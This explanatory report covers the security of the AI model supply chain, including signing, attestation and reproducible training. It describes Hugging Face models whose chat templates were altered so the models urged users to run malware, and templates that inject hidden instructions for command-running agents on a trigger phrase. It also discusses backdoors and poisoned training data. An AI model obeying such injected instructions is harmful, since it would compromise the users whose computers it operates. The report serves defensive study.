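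The owner of a single account uploaded two of the models with a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that software for running models ignores. On 26 November the owner replaced the chat templates with versions that made the models generate text urging users to run a command that would start the hidden program. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a Japanese summary of the case, dates the original uploads to 14 and 16 November. So for at least ten days, people could download files that contained malware but had no means of starting it.

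A user who had pinned one of the original versions would have avoided the new template but would still have had the hidden program on their computer, because those versions already contained it. The download figures don't show how many people got the files before the change.

The other three models contained no hidden program. When a particular phrase appeared, their templates added secret instructions for AI agents that can run commands on the user's computer. This resembles a backdoor in the weights but is much easier to find because the template is readable text. Reading the template online may not be enough, though. Pillar Security warned that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one.

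The evidence for this case comes mainly from one researcher, who also makes the detection tool that the report recommends. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, on the Hong Kong news site HK01, that Hugging Face had removed all five repositories by 29 November, when downloads had reached 2,807. The removal fits Düzgün's account, but the article relies on the same findings, so it isn't independent corroboration. 黃 also describes the files as completely clean at first, whereas Düzgün found that the attacker planted the program and activated it later.

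### Harmful code and harmful weights

In the Privacy Filter and GGUF cases, the reported harm came from scripts, templates and a hidden program, and the weights could have been ordinary. The choice of file format can keep code out of a weights file, but it can't make the weights trustworthy.

Many older models use pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program opens the file. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face with malicious code in pickle files. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that the hub's scanner had not flagged them and that, judging by screenshots of the repositories, they had gone unnoticed for more than eight months. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a trial of a new technique than a full attack.

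Safetensors is a safer alternative. A safetensors file has a header, which gives the name, shape and position of each table of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader doesn't run any of this as code. It also rejects a file if the listed tables don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append a program as in the GGUF case. This removes a serious risk, and publishers can adopt the format without retraining anything.

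The safetensors format doesn't protect a user who runs a malicious script from the same repository. An attacker can also tamper with a model's chat template, which is stored in a separate file. The format doesn't identify who made the weights, and a publisher can replace one safetensors file with another under the same name. Saving weights as safetensors also doesn't remove a backdoor introduced during training.

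Digregorio and colleagues found that labels such as "safe mode" can make users overconfident. They discovered six previously unknown flaws in tools advertised as loading models securely, each of which allowed a malicious model to run code. They tested tools that restore a complete model, such as Keras, whereas safetensors stores only the numbers, so their results don't show that safetensors itself is unsafe. The results do support the conclusion that a file format alone can't guarantee safe loading.

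### Whether anyone can recall a bad model

A hub can disable a harmful repository quickly, but this only stops new downloads. Nguyen and colleagues investigated how far harmful models spread by taking 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged and searching for their names elsewhere. The flagged problems included code that runs when a program opens the file and unsafe operations that run when the model is used.

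| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that also publish packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned models on Hugging Face | 136 | 419 fine-tuned models |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

These figures show potential exposure, not confirmed harm. A program may contain a model's name but never load the model, and an automatic scanner can flag a harmless file. The model with the most references was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. But the search would have missed projects that build a model's name while the program is running.

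One flagged sentiment-classification model shows why models are hard to recall. It had over 655,000 downloads, and its name appeared in 449 GitHub repositories, five of which distributed container images with the model inside. Other publishers had fine-tuned it into 24 more models, only four of which had moved to safetensors. If Hugging Face disabled the original page, all these copies and fine-tuned models would remain.

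The researchers also looked for protective steps in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories. None of the patterns they extracted included a hash check or other verification of a model's origin. Their method searches for recurring code structures, so it could have missed an isolated project that does check. In 261 places where code loaded a flagged file in a risky way, developers had omitted or switched off a safeguard that the library offered. In another 272, the function they used had no such safeguard.

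For ordinary packages, tools such as npm audit and GitHub's Dependabot compare a project's dependencies with published security warnings and alert its developers. Nguyen and colleagues found nothing comparable for models. Scanners publish warnings on the hub, but a program that loads a flagged model doesn't normally show the warning to its user. An alert service would also need a record of which projects use which models, and most of the projects Yasmin and colleagues studied recorded this only in their code.

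Derived models are even harder to recall because each has its own name and hash. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. When they learned of a flaw in a parent model, they relied more on testing their own model's behaviour than on systematically tracing its ancestry. About 7% of invited publishers and 5% of invited users took part. People who care about documentation may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

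Pinning slows a recall in one respect, because a pinned project keeps the bad version until somebody changes the pin, while a project that follows main receives the corrected model automatically. Software developers have a reasonable solution: they pin every dependency and let a tool propose an update when a warning appears. Hubs already have the commits and warnings needed to offer the same service for models. The service would reach descendants only if their publishers had recorded which version of the parent they used.

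## What a signature or attestation on a model proves

Pinning a commit gives a user the same files every time, but it doesn't show that the expected publisher released them. A digital signature can show this, and model publishers have had a common signature format since 2025. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed the format, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), with Google, NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and others.

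### Signing and checking a model

A model is normally a folder of files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises against signing each file separately because users would have to fetch and check many signatures. An attacker could also combine validly signed files from different versions. OMS therefore uses one signature for the whole folder.

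Suppose the publisher of "example-lab/reviews", the review classifier from the earlier example, wants to sign its March version. The signing tool computes a hash of every file and writes the filenames and hashes into a list called a manifest:

| File | Purpose | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | weights | 7be2... |
| config.json | network's shape and output labels | 90af... |
| tokenizer.json | rules for turning text into numbers | c3d1... |

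The tool puts the manifest into a standard layout, so that the same files always produce the same text, and signs it. It then saves the manifest, the signature and the certificate or public key in a small separate file. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that this leaves the model's files unchanged. The method therefore works with any file format.

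To check the model, a user gives the verification tool the folder, the signature file and the signer identity they expect, such as an email address and the service that confirmed it. The tool checks that this identity signed the manifest, recomputes the hash of each file, and compares the results with the manifest. If anyone has changed a single weight since it was signed, the check fails.

The user has to specify the expected signer's identity because anyone can produce a valid signature under their own name. In IBM's *Signature verification*, for example, the command for checking a Granite model requires the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com.

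### Short-lived certificates and the public log

OMS works with keys that a company manages itself, but an attacker who steals such a key can sign models until somebody notices. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the project's own method as the default for machine learning. The signer proves their identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate for a temporary key, as in the Python example. These certificates typically last 10 minutes, according to Meiklejohn and colleagues, so a key stolen the next day is useless.

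Users can still check the model years later, because a public log records that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. The log is a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one. For four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄, the combined hash is

root = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Someone who has the third entry needs only h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂) to recompute the root and confirm that the entry is in the log. The proof stays short as the log grows, at about 30 hashes for a billion entries.

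A company that watches the log can discover that a rogue employee has signed a model in its name, but the log doesn't stop anyone from misusing an identity. Sigstore borrowed this approach from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates that followed the 2011 hack of the certificate authority DigiNotar.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone in control of the named identity signed these exact files and that nobody has changed them since. Meiklejohn and colleagues state that it doesn't show what a model does or how it was made. A publisher could train a model on stolen data with modified code, and the signature would still verify.

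Changes made before signing also go undetected. CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, and recommends a signed statement at both points. NVIDIA signs the models in NGC, its online catalogue, just before publishing them. Its signature therefore lets users detect later changes, but not changes made while the finished weights were on an internal server.

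The signer may not have trained the model. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* illustrates the catalogue's "Signed" badge with a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy. A user would need a signature or hash from Meta to check whether the weights match Meta's release.

An old signature also remains valid after the publisher replaces the model. If example-lab finds a serious flaw in its March version and releases a corrected one in April, an attacker who controls the storage can put the March files and their signature back. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that a check of the signer's identity alone would accept them. It would also accept a different model from the same signer. The paper proposes specifying the expected model name and, where available, its version,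 but how to ensure that the version is recent enough remains an open question.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA says it has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025. Users can verify a model with five commands, which install the checking tool, download the model and its signature, download NVIDIA's certificate, and run the check. The certificate comes from NVIDIA's own servers, so an attacker who controlled them could give a fake model and a matching fake certificate to someone who downloads everything at once. Using a certificate saved earlier would give better protection.

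OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, signs each model during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account. Publishers don't have to do anything extra, which matters because optional signing has failed before. PyPI dropped an older form of signature in 2023, after few publishers had adopted it and users couldn't verify many of the existing signatures.

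Automatic signing proves less, however, because the hub will also sign uploads from an attacker who has stolen a publisher's login. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens in 2023. If the hub both confirms the uploader's identity and makes the signature, a malicious hub could also alter a model and sign the altered version, although the public log would contain some evidence of the abuse. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates this risk can't be right in that case.

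There doesn't seem to be a published count of OMS signatures on Hugging Face. The figure of under 2% at the start of this report comes from 2023 and 2024 and covers the hub's older feature for signing commits, so it doesn't measure OMS adoption. At least one large publisher, IBM, has signed Granite models with OMS.

A signature also gives no protection unless someone checks it. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that enforcement "remains manual" at the point of serving, where a company's machines download a model and start answering requests with it. The paper concerns KServe, a widely used program for running models on Kubernetes. Kubernetes can check the signatures of ordinary container images before it starts a service. But KServe usually downloads the weights after those checks, from an address whose contents can change, so the service starts even if someone has replaced the file.

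Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that checks model signatures automatically, but according to Kliukovkin, it works only on services that an administrator has marked for checking, and it inspects files already in place without controlling the download. Kliukovkin has proposed adding the check to KServe's downloader. In strict mode, a missing signature would stop the service from starting, just as a wrong one would, because an attacker who can replace a model can also delete its signature. This gives the attacker an easy way to stop the service, which Kliukovkin considers an acceptable tradeoff. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal when the paper appeared.

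### Templates and configuration files

A signature on the weights alone doesn't cover other files that affect the model's behaviour. In the review classifier, config.json might state that output 0 means "negative" and output 1 means "positive". If an attacker swaps the two labels, every result will be reversed, but the weights will still have the hash 7be2. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes templates and configuration files as weakly protected, although they can change what users see while the weights stay intact.

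OMS can cover these files because the manifest can list everything in the folder. A file is unprotected if the signer omits it or the user tells the tool to skip it. Some exceptions are reasonable, such as IBM's instruction to ignore the data Git creates when it copies a repository. A checker should also reject files that the manifest doesn't list, or an attacker could add a script without changing any signed file.

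Companies often keep some templates and instructions in their own application, outside the model's folder. The model publisher's signature can't cover those, so the company has to sign or track them itself. This would be fairly easy, since they are mostly small text files that people can review like source code.

### The cost of hashing large models

Signing a hash takes well under a second, but computing the hash requires reading the whole model. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured this on a server with 240 GB of memory, splitting large files into pieces and hashing the pieces in parallel.

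| Model | Size | Time to hash |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 GB | 1 second |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 2 minutes 47 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes |

The 70B model is about nine times as large as the 8B model but took some 160 times as long, probably because it didn't fit in the server's memory and the server had to read from its much slower disk. A publisher can easily spend half an hour once per release, but that may be too long for a company that wants to check a model every time a server loads it.

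*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) proposes hashing the model on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run it. The program divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once, and combines the results in a Merkle tree. The Diffusers flaw let an attacker replace the file between the check and the loading, but *Sentry* prevents this by checking the bytes after they reach the GPU.

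Sentry hashed models up to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor, but that figure is for one hash function, SHA-3, and a baseline that hashed the model as a single stream. For SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions for, Sentry was at most about 30 times as fast on the same GPU. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a 14 GB model in under a second without a GPU by working in parallel, so part of Sentry's advantage probably comes from parallel hashing rather than the GPU itself. Gan and Ghodsi tested models with up to 1.6 billion weights, and Sentry supports only NVIDIA GPUs.

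Sentry can also check datasets. Training programs usually shuffle their examples, which would change an ordinary hash of the whole dataset. Sentry instead hashes each example and adds the results:

total = h(M₁) + h(M₂) + ... + h(Mₙ) mod q

Here M₁ to Mₙ are the examples, h is the hash function, and "mod q" means the total wraps around at a fixed number q. The order doesn't affect the sum, so the program can keep a running total and compare it with the signed value at the end. By then the model has already trained on every example once, so if the check failed, the developers would know to discard that work only after it was done.

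A simpler solution for a first download is to hash the file as it arrives. In Kliukovkin's tests with a 140 GB file, this added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing the file afterwards added 53%. The test machine downloaded only about 63 megabytes per second, so hashing during the download would add more to the delivery time on a much faster connection. Sentry seems more useful for models that a company already has and wants to check again before each use.

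### Attestations about training and release

Publishers can also sign statements about how they made a model. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list six claims about training and six about release:

| Training | Release |
|---|---|
| Datasets: names, versions or hashes, and sampling rules | Model's name, version and hash, and optionally its signer |
| Code: scripts, configuration and commits | File format, with unsafe formats ruled out |
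| Software environment and library versions | Whether custom code comes with the model |
| Settings such as batch size and random seeds (hashed) | Malware scan results and the tools used |
| Type of hardware and driver versions (hashed) | Summary of basic tests |
| Start and end times, and hashes of the logs and output files | Permissions the model needs, such as network access |

The training claims use in-toto, a standard format for statements about how software was made. Each statement has a subject, which gives the model's hash, and a body, which contains the claims. The signature covers both.

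The claims in an attestation differ in how much they reveal. If the repository is public, a reviewer can use a commit identifier to find and read the code. A hash of the training settings reveals almost nothing by itself, but an auditor can use it to check settings that the publisher discloses later. A dataset's name and hash identify it but don't show that its contents are lawful or free of poisoned examples.

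Tan and colleagues propose an admission gate that uses these claims to screen models before they enter a company's systems. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and attestations, scans the files for malicious code, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. If a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code, the gate quarantines it and records what is missing, so the team can ask the publisher for a signature or convert the files to a safer format. If a trial run in an isolated environment detects an attempt to contact an outside server, the gate can block the model.

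The gate could make careful checking routine, and missing evidence would at least have consequences. But this is a position paper with no results yet. Its evaluation plan includes measuring how often the gate stops harmless models, which could determine whether companies use it. If most publishers provide no attestations, a strict gate will quarantine most models, and staff may get used to approving exceptions.

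### Whether attestation only moves the trust

Attestation moves trust from the file to whoever attests to it. Suppose a lab's training software hashes an approved dataset and starts a run, and an attacker who controls the training cluster then slips poisoned examples into the batches. When the run ends, the software hashes the resulting weights and signs a statement that they came from the approved dataset and the correct code. Every hash is correct and the signature is valid, but the statement is false because the model also trained on the poisoned examples.

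The admission gate would probably let this model through. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on backdoored models that lack sufficient provenance, and quarantining those is sensible. A backdoored model with a complete, valid record is a harder case, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scanning files can't reliably reveal such backdoors.

Attacks from inside a lab do happen. In October 2024, news reports revealed that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with the training of its models. Google (2025) argues for model signing but says its guarantee depends on "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". Even that condition isn't enough, because an uncompromised cluster can still train a model on data that someone poisoned months earlier.

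CoSAI recommends that users treat an attestation as a claim by a named party. Users decide whom to trust, and can stop trusting a party whose claim turns out to be false. This works reasonably well for claims that somebody can later disprove, such as a test score, but badly for backdoors, which users may never discover and the publisher may not know about.

CoSAI argues that attackers who want to hide their involvement must compromise several systems, such as the training infrastructure and the service that issues certificates. An attacker inside the training cluster may not need to compromise the certificate service, since the cluster already requests a genuine certificate for every run. SLSA's highest build level keeps the signing key away from the build steps, which makes the provenance record harder to forge but doesn't stop poisoned data from entering the run.

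The objection is therefore correct, but attestation is still useful. Without any signature, a user has to trust the publisher, the hub, the network and every server that stored the file. A signed record from the training run means the user only has to trust the training systems and the signing process, which a lab can guard much more closely. A user who doesn't want to trust those needs independent evidence, such as a repeat of the run by someone else.

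### Hardware-backed attestation

Special hardware can reduce how much users must trust the cluster's operator. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area of memory that even the machine's administrator can't read or change. The processor hashes the program when it loads and signs that hash with a secret key built into the chip. An outsider can then use the manufacturer's certificate to check that a genuine chip ran the expected program. If that program also hashes the training data and the finished weights, an attacker can't simply edit the record.

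Gan and Ghodsi explain that Atlas, a research system from 2025, runs the software that produces its attestations inside protected hardware such as Intel SGX, a feature of some Intel processors. This protects the attestation software, but if the model is trained on ordinary GPUs outside the protected area, an attacker could still interfere with the training, and the attestation software would have to rely on what those GPUs reported.

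NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs now have their own isolation features, so protecting the training computation is becoming more realistic. Gan and Ghodsi treat complete protection as a promising prospect, and Kliukovkin places Atlas "at the research end". Neither paper reports a large training run with hardware attestation from start to finish. Protection would have to cover thousands of GPUs, the connections between them and the systems that supply the data, because one unprotected part could be enough for an attacker.

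The technology is further along for running finished models. KServe has added support for decrypting models inside protected hardware, according to Kliukovkin. This controls who can read the weights but provides no evidence of how they were trained.

Users of hardware-backed attestation also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program inside the protected area. Attestation can't show that the data is sound, so if someone poisoned the dataset before the run, the chip will still correctly attest that the approved program trained on exactly that dataset.

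## Whether a training run can be repeated and checked

A user who doesn't want to rely on a publisher's attestation could in theory repeat the training run and compare hashes, as Debian's volunteers do when they rebuild packages. But two runs of the same recipe usually produce different weights even without tampering, so a mismatch isn't evidence of it. Researchers disagree about whether engineers can fix this.

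### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractions approximately and round the result of nearly every calculation. In double precision, a standard 64-bit format, the order in which a computer adds three numbers can change the answer:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Floating-point addition, the usual computer arithmetic for fractions, is not associative, which means that the result depends on how the terms are grouped. Take the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 first gives a number slightly above 0.3, and the error remains after 0.3 is added. Adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives exactly 0.5, which avoids that error.

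Models usually train in number formats with fewer bits, where rounding errors can be much larger. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. But if the computer adds −65,504 and 1 first, FP16 can't represent the exact result, −65,503, so it rounds back to −65,504 and the final answer is 0.

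Training consists largely of long sums. A GPU splits each sum into parts, works on the parts at the same time, and combines the subtotals. The split depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the size of the batch. Some GPU programs add each subtotal to the running total as soon as it is ready, so the order of addition can vary between two runs on the same machine.

Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a difference in the last digit feeds into every later calculation and can grow. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs using the vendors' ordinary software. Both runs started from identical weights and used the same text in the same order. Their losses differed from the first step, by a median of 0.75% on web text and by over 13% at the worst step. The experiment used a four-bit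 format, which is more sensitive to these effects than the usual 16 bits.

### Fused operations, random numbers and data order

Two chips can also get different results when they add in the same order. Many calculations have the form a × b + c. A chip can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or it can "fuse" the two operations and round only once. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6. With separate operations, 1.69 rounds to 1.7 and the answer is 0.1. With a fused operation, the answer is 0.09. Compilers select the method automatically and don't select the same one for every chip.

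Chips also treat extremely small numbers differently. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default, according to *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026).

Most training software on NVIDIA hardware relies on cuBLAS, a closed library for multiplying matrices that picks one of several methods depending on the matrices' dimensions, so programmers may not know which calculation they are running. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a driver update can change the bits of a result even if the program stays the same.

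Random numbers cause more obvious differences. A training program uses them to set the initial weights and shuffle the data. Developers normally fix the seed, the starting number used to generate the random sequence, but different hardware platforms can produce different sequences from the same seed. A counter-based generator avoids this by computing each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.

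The order of the data often depends on the number of GPUs, because conventional software divides the examples among them differently when that number changes. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) introduces a data loader that avoids this by keeping each overall batch identical, provided the data recipe stays fixed.

### Determinism, bitwise reproducibility and similar models

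A company that wants to repeat a failed step on its own cluster needs only determinism, which covers repeats on the same machine and software. An outside auditor with different hardware needs bitwise reproducibility. Rhyner and colleagues also test whether the result stays the same when developers divide the work differently among the GPUs, which matters to an auditor who has one GPU instead of a thousand.

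Vendors don't use "reproducible" and "deterministic" consistently. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* uses "reproducible" for a seeded run that follows the same course on the same hardware and software, and lists bitwise determinism as a separate goal. PyTorch, the most common training framework, has a deterministic mode that substitutes slower but repeatable operations and stops with an error if none exists. Yang and colleagues note that the mode's guarantee covers only one release on one platform.

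Making training deterministic can require specific changes to the software setup. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to repeatable training with the vLLM inference software, tells users to uninstall one fast attention library and choose particular settings for cuBLAS and for communication between GPUs. A training recipe that omits such details may not be repeatable even on identical machines.

Training a similar model is much easier than reproducing the same weights bit for bit. *MoE Pretraining* (2026), a paper on large-scale training, is subtitled "Parallelism Layout Changes the Model, Not Quality". Two runs can reach about the same average quality and still differ on particular questions. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models, after retraining, got individual examples wrong that they had previously got right.

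Similar scores from a repeated training run can help a scientist judge whether a method works, but they are poor evidence against tampering. A backdoored model can score as well as a clean one on ordinary tests.

### The claim that training can't be repeated

Cesarano and Monperrus wrote in April 2026 that training is "inherently non-reproducible". They say the order of work on the GPU, floating-point rounding and the framework's choice of operations cause differences that build up over millions of steps. They conclude that nobody can check a model by retraining it and comparing hashes. They suggest using hashes to check the deterministic parts of the process, such as data preparation and quantization, and relying on attestation for the training itself.

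The causes of variation between training runs are real, but they don't make it inevitable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes deterministic GPU programs for the entire training process "with minimal performance overhead". According to Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library. GPU units used to add to a shared total in whatever order they finished. DeepSeek gave each unit a separate space for its subtotal, then combined the subtotals in a fixed order. The claim about overhead is DeepSeek's own. The company had a practical reason to do this work, because deterministic training makes faults much easier to find.

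NVIDIA added similar features to Megatron Core, its software for training large models, in 2026. Rhyner and colleagues list the reported slowdown as 2%. The features cover repeated runs with the same configuration, so the result can still change if the number of GPUs or the way the work is divided changes. An outsider would need to rent a matching cluster to check the run.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls bit-exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem", but much of its evidence comes from running finished models, not training them. In one test, an 8-billion-weight model gave identical answers in 1,000 repeated runs, with a throughput loss of about 61.5%. Later work reduced the loss to about 34%. Training is harder to repeat exactly because errors accumulate in the weights. However, the paper also cites a project that extended the method to reinforcement learning.

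Cesarano and Monperrus's claim is true of how most developers train models today, but not in principle. The clearest counterexample is a complete training run designed for outsiders to check.

### Open-1B

Open-1B is a language model with 1.61 billion weights, made by the company Gensyn. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. They published the data, the training code, a checkpoint every 100 training steps, and hashes for every step. They also released a program that repeats individual steps on ordinary hardware, including laptops with Apple chips.

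All the arithmetic goes through RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations. It adds numbers in one fixed order on every chip and never fuses multiplication with addition. Since Apple's GPUs discard extremely small numbers, RepOps discards them everywhere. When taking an average, some chips divide while others multiply by the reciprocal, and the results can differ in the last bit, so RepOps always multiplies by the reciprocal.

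The training data forms one canonical stream that doesn't depend on the cluster. Random generators, all seeded from 42, choose which source supplies the next document and the order of files within each source and documents within each file. The program joins the documents and cuts the result into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. With R GPUs, window m goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder when m is divided by R. Adding GPUs changes which GPU processes a window but not which windows belong to a step.

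To audit a step, a single device does the work of all 48 GPUs one after another. It calculates each GPU's share of the gradient, the set of directions in which the weights should move. Then it adds these shares in the same order as the cluster did. The cluster had six machines with eight GPUs each, so the device first adds up the eight shares within each machine and then combines the six machine totals, n₁ to n₆, like this:

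total = ((n₁ + n₂) + (n₃ + n₄)) + (n₅ + n₆)

Any other grouping could change the last bits. The device then updates the weights and compares their hash with the published one. A mismatch means the published step didn't follow the declared recipe, or one of the two computers made an error.

The run took 80,957 steps over 29.5 days. Engineering problems split it into seven segments, each restarted from an earlier checkpoint, so some steps ran twice. The team used the hashes of these repeated steps to validate the restarts. This was a useful test under real conditions, though it took place on the team's own cluster.

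### What Open-1B cost

Open-1B's slowdown compared with an optimized PyTorch version is usually given as 5.2 times on all six machines and 6.8 times on a single machine. These figures somewhat understate the slowdown from RepOps, because Open-1B did most of its calculations with fast 8-bit numbers while the PyTorch version used 16 bits. When RepOps also used 16 bits, it was about 9 times slower than PyTorch on six machines and 12 times slower on one.

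The comparison also leaves out the hashing, which took about six seconds per step. With hashing on, the cluster processed 169,400 tokens per second, compared with 1,136,000 for PyTorch, or 6.7 times as many. At PyTorch's speed, the same machines could have finished the training in about four days instead of 27.8. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate most of the hashing time by hashing on the GPUs, so some of the slowdown is due to this being an early version.

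Open-1B averages 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. OLMo 2 trained on ten times as many tokens, so the gap doesn't show that reproducible arithmetic harms quality. But the extra cost of that arithmetic did limit how much the team could train Open-1B.

### How much of Open-1B anyone has checked

"Fully auditable" means that people can check every step, not that anyone has. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps and together cover the whole run. Their paper doesn't report how long a replay takes or how many steps outsiders have checked.

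Based on the speed on a single machine, one H100 would need roughly 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and roughly 2.4 years to repeat the entire run. A laptop would take far longer.

The spacing of the checkpoints may add to the work of checking. The full state of the model is public only every 100 steps, with only hashes for the steps in between. Checking step 150 would apparently mean starting from the checkpoint at step 100 and working forward. In the worst case, checking one step could take about a day on an H100. A dishonest trainer would know that the steps right after a checkpoint are the quickest to check.

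RepOps is also proprietary. If auditors use Gensyn's library to check Gensyn's model, an error in the library could affect the original run and every replay alike. An independent implementation would make a match more convincing, much as an unrelated compiler does in Wheeler's test.

The final hash only commits Donaghy and colleagues to one account of the training run. They write that it "definitively proves" that the model was trained as declared, but the proof comes from people repeating the steps.

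### Exact sums instead of a fixed order

CertiSum avoids much of Open-1B's slowdown by adding numbers without rounding. The order of a sum then doesn't matter, so each GPU can use whatever order is fastest. Very low precision makes it easier to avoid rounding.

CertiSum works with MXFP4, a format that stores each number in about four bits. Numbers come in blocks of 32 with a shared scale, and before scaling, each is 0 or plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Doubling these values gives whole numbers no larger than 12 in size, so the product of two is at most 144. If all the blocks have the same scale, a sum of 4,096 such products can't exceed 589,824. The GPU's running total can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, exactly, so it never rounds, and adding the products in any order gives the same result.

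When the scales differ widely, the total can need more digits than the GPU keeps. CertiSum therefore quickly computes an upper limit for each sum and recalculates the result exactly if the limit is too high. On a collection of educational web pages, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results were small enough to be exact regardless of the order of addition. For attention, the part of a language model that relates words to each other, CertiSum uses the slower exact method from the start.

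Rhyner and colleagues trained their 8-billion-weight model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs with CertiSum, and the weights matched bit for bit. They also matched on AMD hardware when the researchers switched between one, two and four GPUs during the run. Without exact sums, the loss began to differ at step 41, right after the first switch.

Compared with a similar four-bit program that doesn't guarantee exact sums, CertiSum increased the time per step by 11.8% to 60.5% with larger inputs and by up to 77.3% with smaller ones. With larger inputs, it was still as fast as ordinary 16-bit training or up to 1.24 times faster.

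The main weakness of the comparison between vendors is its scale. It covered about 820,000 tokens on up to four GPUs, whereas Open-1B's run covered 400 billion tokens. Both experiments were bitwise reproducible, but only Open-1B's was a complete training run.

### Reproducing a GPU's arithmetic on a CPU

Hawkeye, by Badash and colleagues, requires no changes to the trainer's software and has the auditor do the work instead. It simulates the matrix multiplication of NVIDIA GPUs on a CPU, including all the rounding. The auditor only needs to know which type of GPU did the original calculation.

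NVIDIA doesn't fully document how its chips add numbers, so the researchers had to find out by experiment. They put very small numbers in the same sum as very large ones that cancel each other. If the chip adds the large numbers together first, they cancel and the small ones remain in the result. Otherwise, the small ones are lost to rounding. By trying different groups of numbers, the researchers could work out the order of addition.

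The same sum can give different results on different GPUs. One sum whose correct answer is 0.002 gives 0.0020 on NVIDIA's A100 and 0 on its L40S. Hawkeye had to imitate these differences, and it exactly reproduced matrix multiplications as large as 4,096 by 4,096 for three generations of GPU and three number formats.

A complete training step includes much more than matrix multiplication, such as attention and the exchange of gradients between GPUs. An auditor would need exact versions of these operations too, and the original software would have to run them in a known order. Yang and colleagues have supplied part of what an auditor would need by reconstructing how cuBLAS orders its calculations on newer NVIDIA GPUs, except for one bug they found in it.

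| Method | What matches bit for bit | Slowdown for the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Repeated runs with the same setup | 2% |
| Open-1B | Training steps on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times, without hashing |
| CertiSum | Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, with the work divided in different ways | 11.8–60.5% with larger inputs |
| Hawkeye | Matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA GPU and an ordinary processor | None |

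### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

Long before Open-1B, researchers looked for ways to check training without exact reproducibility. In proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves checkpoints and records the data used between them. A verifier repeats selected stretches of the run and accepts the record if the new weights are close enough to the saved ones.

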